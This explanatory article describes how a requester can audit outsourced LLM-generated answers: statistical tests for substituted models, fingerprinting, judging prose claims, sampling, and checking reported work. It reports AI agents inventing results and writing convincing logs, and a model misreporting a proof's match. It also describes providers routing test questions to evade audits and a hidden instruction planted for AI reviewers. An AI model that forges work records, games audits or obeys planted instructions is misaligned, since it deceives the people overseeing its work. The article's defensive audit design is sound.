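A token's *surprisal* is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. A token with 50% probability has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with 1% has 4.6. To score an answer, the requester adds up the differences between the actual surprisals and the ones the model would produce on average, then divides the sum by its standard deviation. The requester chooses the temperature that brings the average score of the whole batch closest to zero, and counts the answers that still score above 3. The number allowed is set by running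 the ordered model under 16 to 19 legitimate settings. It is between five and eight out of 200, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

Mei and colleagues tested 26 honest endpoints, each a single model offered by a single service. None had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. The table shows how often 200 answers of up to 400 tokens were enough to detect different substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B.

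| Substitute | 5% of answers substituted | 10% substituted | 25% substituted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model in the same family | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Similar models were hard to catch in this test because the requester raised an alarm only once six answers looked odd. At a 10% substitution rate, the sample contains about 20 substituted answers, so nearly a third of them have to look odd. At 5%, it contains only about ten, so more than half have to. Doubling the sample to 400 answers raised detection of the third substitute from 69% to 93% at the 10% rate, but made no difference for the last substitute.

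This method suits the running example because it uses ordinary answers. The requester can wait until the workers have committed to all 10,000, then score a random 200, which takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. The results come from TokenRhythm Technologies, the company that developed the method. The method doesn't reliably detect compression, since endpoints with 4-bit weights passed when the answers were short. A failed test also doesn't prove substitution, since one endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of the time on short answers and 99% on longer ones.

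### Comparing samples from two sources

If the developer doesn't publish the weights, the requester may still be able to query a trusted copy, such as the developer's own service. They can send the same prompts to the worker and the trusted copy and test whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed such a test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). As Cai and colleagues describe it, the similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is

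average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at an average of 12 of their first 50 positions, as do two answers from the worker, but an answer from the trusted copy and one from the worker match at an average of only nine. The statistic is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9), or 6. It would be close to zero if both sets came from the same model. To check whether 6 could be due to chance, the requester mixes all the answers, randomly splits them into two new sets and recalculates the statistic, repeating this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give 6 or more, the requester concludes that the sources differ.

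Cai and colleagues tried this on quantized copies, using 25 prompts. With three smaller models, the test usually detected the copy less than 20% of the time, even when the copy wrote every answer. It did better on two models with 70 billion parameters, but when the copy wrote only a fifth of the answers, the detection rate fell to about 5%, no better than the false alarm rate. Mei and colleagues adapted the test and set its threshold to tolerate the various legitimate settings. Their version never detected 10% substitution with 200 short answers.

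### Fingerprints from one-word answers

When asked to choose at random, language models favour some answers over others, and different models favour different ones. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. The frequencies of these answers form a *fingerprint* that the requester can compare with one from a trusted copy of the stated model.

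Bruckner collected fingerprints from 165 models in July 2026, using ten tasks, such as naming a colour, a city or an animal, in four languages. The collection cost less than $35. He reports the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where honest endpoints fail as often as wrong models pass.

| Question and language combinations | Requests, at 15 each | Equal error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
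| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

At an error rate of 7.3%, a requester testing 20 honest workers would have a 78% chance of flagging at least one. The true rate could be higher, because Bruckner's honest cases compare two halves of one model's answers. When he compared the same model across different providers, the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.88. Some of those providers may have altered the model, so it isn't clear how many of these mismatches were false alarms.

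Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, report much lower error rates with five multiple-choice questions, each asked 50 times. They compared the worker's answers with 1,000 answers per question from a trusted endpoint. For the four ordered models they examined in most detail, their verdict was right more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost less than five cents. However, they tested only 16 models, under fixed settings and with the substitute answering every request. Changing the settings could make a service fail the audit even when it was running the right model. *AgentProv* (2026) also warns that tests based on text can falsely accuse honest providers. It instead fingerprints a model by which tools it chooses to use.

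Bruckner distinguishes three types of dishonest provider. The first uses a different model for every request without looking at the contents, and a fingerprint can catch it. The second recognises the test questions and sends only those to the right model. Bruckner argues that a requester can avoid this by rewording the questions, but leaves it to future work to test whether the fingerprint survives rewording. The third imitates the right model's answers. Bruckner doesn't claim to catch this type, but argues that a good enough imitation would cost about as much as running the model.

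The second type is a serious problem in the running example because these questions are planted items, and 250 requests for a random number would stand out among 500 ordinary questions.

### Workers who substitute only some answers

Even if a worker can't recognise the test questions, a fingerprint is poor at detecting partial substitution. If the worker sends a share π of the requests to another model, the probability of any particular answer becomes

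(1 − π) × probability from the ordered model + π × probability from the substitute

Suppose the ordered model answers "47" 70% of the time and the substitute 10% of the time. If the substitute answers every request, the difference is obvious after a handful of requests. If it answers 10% of them, "47" comes up 64% of the time. By the formula for imperfect judges, distinguishing that from 70% with a 5% chance of each kind of error takes about 660 requests. If the substitute answers only 5% of requests, it takes about 2,600.

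Averaging Token-DiFR scores over the whole delivery has the same weakness. If only 5% of the answers come from a 4-bit copy, the average moves a twentieth as far as it would if they all did, and the requester needs roughly 400 times as many tokens. Judging each sampled answer separately works better. With 300 tokens per answer, a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, about 135 answers are enough to distinguish 5% substitution from none.

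| Method | What the requester needs | Unit of sampling | Detection limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token-DiFR | Weights and a shared seed | Token, grouped by answer | 5% of answers from a 4-bit copy, with about 135 answers |
| API-TAIL | Weights | Answer | From 5% to over 25% of answers, depending on the substitute, with 200 answers |
| Two-sample test | A trusted copy to query | Several answers to each prompt | Above 20% of answers for an 8-bit copy |
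| One-word fingerprint | A trusted copy to query | Repeated request | 10% of requests in the "47" example, with about 660 requests |

### Evidence from commercial services

Audits of commercial services have found many differences in what is served under the same model name. Bruckner reports that a test by Gao and colleagues found 11 of 31 endpoints for Llama models gave answers that didn't fit the published weights. Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of providers, with both providers in each pair offering the same model. In ten pairs, the two versions were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. The most extreme case was Llama 3.2 3B, whose Cloudflare and Parasail versions were 0.716 apart, while different models were typically 0.463 apart.

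Bruckner also found that palmyra-x5, which Writer markets as its own model, had almost the same fingerprint as an openly published Qwen model. The two fingerprints were no further apart than those from two halves of one model's answers usually are. He doesn't allege fraud in any of these cases, since updated weights, permitted quantization or other changes to the service could also explain a difference.

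An accidental fault can look just like a substituted model. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that prevented its service from choosing the most likely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in replies to English prompts. The company took weeks to notice. A statistical test would have flagged the service even though it was running the right model.

### A finished batch with nothing to compare

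A requester without the weights, the seed or a trusted copy of the model can still train a classifier to recognise each likely model's style, if they have older samples of its text. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier identified the right model about 98% of the time when the models came from different families, and about 80% when they were a larger and a smaller model from the same family. They then trained classifiers to distinguish each of four models from a quantized copy of itself, using 10,000 training texts per version. Accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

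Without such samples, the requester can compare the workers with one another. If each of the 20 workers received 500 randomly chosen questions, their answers should be similar in length, vocabulary and layout. A worker whose answers stand out may have used another model or just different settings. This comparison can't detect a substitute model that all the workers used.

Statements in the text about which model wrote it are nearly worthless as evidence. Models can often name their family or developer, but when Cai and colleagues asked about size or quantization, fewer than 5% of the answers were correct. A worker can also instruct a model to identify itself as a different one. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes examining the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services provide, since users often can't control the prompts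 or the sampling. The requester would need to have kept those summaries with the answers.

### Origin and quality

Even a perfect test of origin wouldn't show that the answers are right. In Cai and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 70B answered 78.2% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. An 8-bit copy scored 77.8%, so a worker who secretly used it would return answers almost as good.

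A requester also can't rely on the quality of the answers to reveal which model wrote them. Distinguishing those two scores by marking answers right or wrong, with a 5% chance of each kind of error, would take about 170,000 questions. A much weaker substitute is easier to notice. Llama 3 8B scored 62.8%, and about 92 questions would distinguish it from the 70B model.

How much the origin matters depends on why the requester ordered the work. A researcher studying how one model behaves can't use answers from another, however accurate they are. Someone who just needs 10,000 correct answers may not mind which model wrote them, and would do better to spend time checking their accuracy rather than their origin.

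## Free text: is the content sound and was the work done?

An answer can come from the right model and still be wrong. The content of prose is harder to check than a number because there is no single correct text to compare it with, and two sound answers to the same question may not share a sentence. An answer may also contain nine true statements and one false one, so someone has to decide how much error makes a defect.

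A fluent text is also no more likely to be right than a clumsy one. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians ran First Proof, a test of ten research problems with unpublished solutions. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the models the group tried confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up when experts read them. OpenAI entered its own attempts and conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Models have improved since. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a second batch of ten problems, expert referees passed an answer from at least one of the four systems tested on at least seven, though the answers to all ten still had to be refereed.

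Judges tend to be worst at catching the errors that matter most. Almost anyone will notice an answer that ignores the question, but a wrong dose or a missing "not" is a one-word error in an otherwise good answer, and a judge who reads quickly will pass it.

An answer can also be literally right but useless. Jenne and colleagues asked models to prove or refute 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers. Some of the counterexamples were trivial objects, such as a graph with a single point, which the mathematicians had probably never meant to include. Several responses suggested how to reword the conjecture to rule out the counterexample. Whether a trivial counterexample counts as a defect depends on what the requester wanted.

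### Turning prose into something a judge can mark

Suppose one of the 10,000 questions asks why the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed. A worker answers that the bridge opened in July 1940 and fell four months later, when a wind of 40 miles an hour matched its natural frequency. A judge asked only whether this is a good answer will probably pass it.

Splitting the text into claims makes the judge's task more definite. Of the four claims here, the opening date, the date of the collapse and the wind speed are right. The fourth, the cause, is a popular explanation that engineers generally reject. They attribute the collapse to flutter, in which a twisting deck draws energy from a steady wind. Many physics textbooks have given the popular version, so the verdict depends on which sources the judge consults. The requester should therefore name the reference works in advance.

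*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) describes a model judge that works this way at Indeed, a job-search company. The judge extracts the claims from a text, marks each as verified, fabricated or not found in the source document, and combines the marks into a verdict. The paper compares this with asking a single overall question, using GPT-4.1-mini and 476 samples for each criterion. Splitting the judgment this way raised accuracy from 96.2% to 98.7% on whether an attribution was present, and from 80.5% to 88.1% on whether it was accurate. These accuracy figures don't show how many false attributions the judge missed, but they suggest that it is much easier to tell whether a text names a source than whether it represents the source correctly.

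A judge can't assess a claim that the extraction step skips. The system in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) checks the mathematics in scientific papers and has to list every numbered equation it leaves out, with a reason. For ordinary prose, the requester could number the sentences and have the judge account for each one.

Checking many claims per answer also multiplies false flags. Suppose an answer has ten claims and counts as defective if the judge flags any of them. A judge who passes 99% of sound claims will pass only about 90% of sound answers, and one who passes 95% of sound claims will pass about 60%. The written rules for marking, or *rubric*, therefore have to limit the count to claims that matter, and deciding which ones matter takes judgement. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of mistakes in research mathematics, warns that models tend to confuse important errors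 with harmless typos, since either may involve only a couple of symbols. It also warns that errors inserted on purpose can be unnatural, so a judge who catches planted errors may not do as well with real ones.

*Analyzing Costs and Accuracy of Validation Mechanisms for Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Hirth, Hoßfeld and Tran-Gia, 2012) compares two ways of using a majority vote. In the first, several people do the same task and the most common result is accepted, which doesn't work for essays because no two will match. In the second, one person writes the essay and several raters vote on whether it is acceptable, which usually costs less than writing it. If each rater is wrong 8% of the time, a majority of three is right 98.2% of the time and a majority of five 99.5%. These figures assume that the raters make unrelated mistakes, but most of them might accept the same popular explanation of the bridge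 collapse.

If the judge is a model, the requester should also look for text addressed to it. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a paper with an instruction to AI reviewers hidden in a figure, in tiny type the same colour as the graph. Converting answers to plain text makes such instructions visible to people, but a model may still follow them, so a program should search for them before the judging starts.

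### Sampling claims or whole answers

Claims from the same answer are not separate items for sampling. Counting six answers with ten claims each as a sample of 60 can make the sample seem large enough to detect a 5% defect rate when it is not.

The calculation fails because false claims tend to occur together. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that translates mathematics papers into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Reviewers compared 494 translated statements from 20 papers with the originals and found 21 that changed the meaning, all in seven of the papers. If the papers were equally long and the errors had been spread at random, about 13 papers would have had at least one.

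Suppose that one answer in ten is bad, with half its claims false, and the other answers are sound, so that 5% of all claims are false. If the requester checks six whole answers at random, there is a 53% chance that all six are sound and the problem is missed. Checking one random claim from each of 60 answers lowers that chance to 4.6%.

A standard formula from survey statistics expresses the loss. If the requester checks m claims in each of n answers,

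effective number of claims = n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ measures how alike the claims in one answer are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than claims from different answers, and 1 if each answer is either all true or all false. In the example, ρ is about 0.42, so 60 claims from six answers are worth about 13 independent ones.

Sampling single claims is best when the requester wants to know what share of the claims are false and can check each one quickly. In a similar design, Jenne and colleagues drew 200 papers at random and then one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures wouldn't dominate. A requester who samples this way must give more weight to claims from longer answers to estimate the share of false claims in the whole lot.

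Sampling whole answers is better than sampling individual claims when the requester has to accept or reject answers, or when most of the time goes into understanding an answer rather than looking up its claims. In the example, a tenth of the answers are defective, so a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one defective answer. Reading whole answers is also the only way to notice omissions, since an answer about a medicine can contain only true claims and still leave out a dangerous interaction.

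### False reports of work

A text can be correct but misrepresent the work behind it. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only located existing papers. The mathematician who runs the website that listed the problems explained that he used "open" for problems he didn't know a solution to. A judge who checked only the mathematics could have passed all ten solutions without noticing the false claim about their origin.

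Similarly, in the running example, an answer might give the correct population of a town and add that the worker looked it up in the latest census, although the worker's machine had no internet connection. Checking the population won't reveal that this claim is false, so the judge needs some record of the work itself.

| Reported work | What the judge needs | What can still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
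| "I ran the experiment five times" | The code, data, seeds and a log of the runs | The experiment may test the wrong thing |
| "1,000 people completed the survey" | Individual responses and records of recruitment and payment | Respondents may have pasted in a chatbot's answers |
| "I read both essays and rated them" | A record of the time spent and the keys pressed | The worker may have copied the rating from another screen |
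| "This study supports the claim" | The reference and the relevant passage | The study itself may be wrong |

The first row matters most for AI *agents*, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. *MLR-Bench* (2025) tests whether agents can do machine-learning research and write it up. Its instructions forbid fake data and synthetic results, and require the agent to save its results, figures and a log of the experiment in one folder. The agent may still invent results, but a judge can compare the folder with the finished paper. The judge can pick a number in the paper, find it in the results file, trace it to the run in the log that produced it, and rerun the code. If the paper reports five runs and the log contains only one, the report is false even if the average is about right.

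An agent that can invent a result can also write a convincing log. The log is much better evidence if the computer that runs the experiments records it automatically, somewhere the agent can't edit. Otherwise the judge has to rerun a random sample of the experiments.

Raw data can matter just as much in research by people. Retraction Watch reports that a psychology journal retracted a paper describing an online survey of 1,923 adults after its sole author refused to share the data with the editors. Critics had already noticed that the bars in one chart didn't match their labels. Without the data, the editors couldn't tell whether the survey had been invented. A requester should therefore make the records part of the order and count missing ones as a defect.

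It is harder to check whether a paid annotator personally did the reading. Hirth and colleagues describe two methods from before chatbots. One is to ask workers questions that only somebody who had read the article could answer, and the other is to monitor what they do during the task. The first is now much weaker, since a worker can paste the article and the questions into a chatbot. Agreement between annotators is also weaker evidence, because annotators who secretly use the same model will agree even where it is wrong.

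References are the easiest evidence to check, because a program can look up whether each cited work exists. Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, according to Retraction Watch. About one paper in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. The team used AI to separate made-up references from real ones with informally abbreviated titles, which a simple search would also have flagged.

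At that rate, a random sample would need about 830 papers for a 95% chance of including at least one with an invented reference. Where references are easy to look up, it makes more sense to check every reference in the lot and have the judge focus on whether the real sources support the claims.

### Signs that appear only across the lot

A sampled answer may look fine until the requester finds the same text under another question. Random samples rarely reveal such copies. If a worker uses one answer twice, a sample of 200 from the 10,000 answers has about a 0.04% chance of including both copies. A program can compare all the answers, for example by counting the five-word sequences that each pair shares.

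This produces false alarms because it makes so many comparisons. Ten thousand answers form nearly 50 million pairs, so if one unrelated pair in 100,000 looks like a copy by chance, the program will list about 500 unrelated pairs. Answers can also match without copying because two questions are nearly the same or because a model reuses stock phrases in separate runs. Jenne and colleagues noticed that the models' counterexamples to quite different conjectures sometimes included a similarly worded paragraph headed "Scope".

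*Too little variety* is another possible sign. A worker who fills in a template may return 500 answers with the same opening and almost the same length. An honest worker may do the same if they run the model at a low temperature or if their instructions ask for a fixed format. Comparing workers who received random questions helps, but a requester who compares 20 workers on ten such features makes 200 comparisons. At a 5% false alarm rate, about ten of those comparisons will look suspicious even if every worker is honest.

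Checking which workers made a repeated error can help show where it came from. When the same wrong date appears in answers from 15 workers, the ordered model probably produced it. If the date appears repeatedly in only one worker's answers, that worker may have used a different model or written a template by hand.

None of these signs is strong enough to justify rejecting a worker, but the requester can use them to decide which answers to check next. The requester must leave those extra checks out of the defect rate estimated from the random sample. If the requester reads 50 suspicious answers and finds 20 defects, that doesn't mean 40% of the lot is defective.

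### Machine-checked proofs and papers that need readers

The work needed to check a text depends heavily on its form. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean. A computer can check every step of those proofs, so nobody has to sample them, but the other results need expert readers.

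Even a Lean proof needs some reading. The computer checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so somebody still has to compare that statement with the claim in the manuscript. *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the release. One manuscript claims that a certain two-dimensional object exists, but the Lean version doesn't require the object to be two-dimensional. OpenAI's own notes mention the omission, but to see it in the code, a reader has to follow the definitions behind the main statement. When the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the whole project, it wrongly reported that the statement and the claim matched.

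People miss such differences too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how a team translated 50 theorems by hand and reviewed the translations. AI models later found mistakes in 11 of them, which the team confirmed and corrected.

The written argument can also be wrong when the Lean proof is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a deliberately faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate this proof into Lean. Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Lean therefore confirmed the theorem without checking the written proof.

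They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch may not matter to a requester who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters to anyone who wants to learn from the paper or reuse its intermediate steps.

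The manuscripts without Lean proofs have to be checked as ordinary prose. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of one sign error, which invalidated an argument in the first and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised 14 more. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the problems, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

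How well a manuscript reads is a poor guide to whether its proof is correct. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. She also asked a chatbot about one of the most prominent results, which it called a serious hallucination. Neither the colleague's difficulty nor the chatbot's answer shows that a proof is wrong.

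As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent random sample of the manuscripts. Shen and colleagues examined 201 main theorems from 173 Lean projects with a model's help, but they call the review preliminary and have not finished the human part. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) looked for new ideas in 38 of the 372 groups of related results but did not certify the proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release and that many of the results would be publishable in top journals if correct.

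A random sample would be feasible. The natural unit is the group rather than the manuscript, because manuscripts in the same group can share an error. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that each group may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. If 58% of the 372 groups lack a Lean proof, about 216 groups need checking. If a tenth of those contain a serious error, a sample of 28 has a 95% chance of including at least one flawed group. The organisers should sample the original versions, which OpenAI keeps public, because it has already corrected some manuscripts.

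Judging the sample would be the hard part. Scientific American reported that experts would need days to vet the First Proof submissions properly and might still miss errors. The result would also apply only to the published manuscripts. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company published the results it considered significant. The error rate among the unpublished results could be much higher.

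### A plan for the 10,000 answers

The requester in the running example can start with checks that need no judge. A program looks up every reference, searches for near-copies and lists any text addressed to a model. If some questions concern medicine doses or other dangerous subjects, a person reads all of those answers separately.

For the rest, the requester writes a rubric that defines two kinds of defect. A *blatant invention* is an answer that doesn't address the question, or one that depends on an event, quotation or source that doesn't exist. A *subtle error* is a mistake in a claim that the conclusion depends on, or the omission of something that would change the conclusion. The requester also lists the reference works in the rubric and excludes awkward wording, unnecessary length and harmless slips as defects.

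The requester then draws ten answers at random from each of the 20 workers, 200 in total. A first judge reads them all, which takes about 33 hours at ten minutes per answer. If most of the answers are sound, the first judge will flag about 20. A second, better judge rereads every flagged answer, mixed with some that the first judge passed. Only defects that both judges confirm count towards an alarm.

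Suppose calibration gives the rates in the next table and the two judges make unrelated mistakes. Suppose also that the ordered model never produces a blatant invention but makes a subtle error in 1% of its answers, a rate the requester accepts.

| | Blatant invention | Subtle error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First judge's sensitivity | 95% | 60% |
| Sensitivity of both judges together | 90% | 57% |
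| Specificity of both judges together | 99.75% | 99.75% |
| Confirmed defects that raise an alarm | 3 | 5 |
| False alarm rate for a faithful delivery | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Detection limit | 3.2%, or about 320 answers | 7.5%, or about 750 answers |

To calculate the limit for subtle errors, the requester first finds the flag rate at which a sample of 200 has a 5% chance of containing four confirmed flags or fewer. This is 4.5%. The defect rate p then follows from

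p × 0.57 + (1 − p) × 0.0025 = 0.045

which gives 7.5%. The same steps give 3.2% for blatant invention.

The second limit depends heavily on the share of subtle errors that actually occur that the first judge catches, which is uncertain. If the judge catches only 30% of them, rather than 60%, the limit rises to about 15%. Even at 60%, a delivery with 3% subtle errors, three times the accepted rate, would pass about 65% of the time.

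False alarm rates are sensitive to the judges' specificity. If it is really 99.25%, they rise to about 19% for invention and 12% for subtle errors. Testing the judges on 500 sound answers can barely distinguish a specificity of 99.25% from one of 99.75%, so a requester who might withhold pay based on the result should test them on more.

The plan will almost certainly catch a worker who invents every answer, since about nine of their ten sampled answers will produce confirmed flags. It has about a 90% chance of catching a worker who invents half. A worker who invents 5% will probably go undetected, as in the earlier examples. After an alarm, the requester draws a larger sample from the workers whose answers contained the defects. If those workers used shared seeds, the requester also reruns the defective answers to see whether the model they ordered makes the same mistakes.

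### Auditing 30 to 50 rows

Companies that sell data labelling often recommend much smaller samples. For example, Appen's help page *How to* advises customers to audit their finished results and suggests that 30 to 50 rows are typically enough, though more rows give a better estimate. The customer puts the rows in random order, enters their own answer beside the worker's, and uses the spreadsheet to count the matches.

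The random order is sound, but the customer can see the worker's answer while choosing their own, so the judging isn't blind. Hiding the column of worker's answers until the end would fix this. Counting exact matches works only for short answers such as categories, because two good paragraphs about the same bridge would be worded differently.

With a perfect judge and an alarm at the first defect, the detection limit is 9.5% for 30 rows and 5.8% for 50. If the judge catches only 60% of defects and never flags a sound row, the limits rise to about 16% and 10%. The estimate of overall accuracy is also rough. In Appen's example, one column is 93% accurate and another 83%. If the 83% figure came from 50 rows, its margin of error would be about ten percentage points.

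Appen recommends the audit mainly as a way to find confusing questions and improve the instructions before the next run. Fifty rows are enough for that, since a problem that affects a fifth of the rows will turn up about ten times, but they are too few to decide whether to accept the 10,000 answers. If 5% of the answers contained subtle errors and the judge caught 60% of those, an audit of 50 would find no errors about 22% of the time. The audit would also include only two or three answers from each worker.
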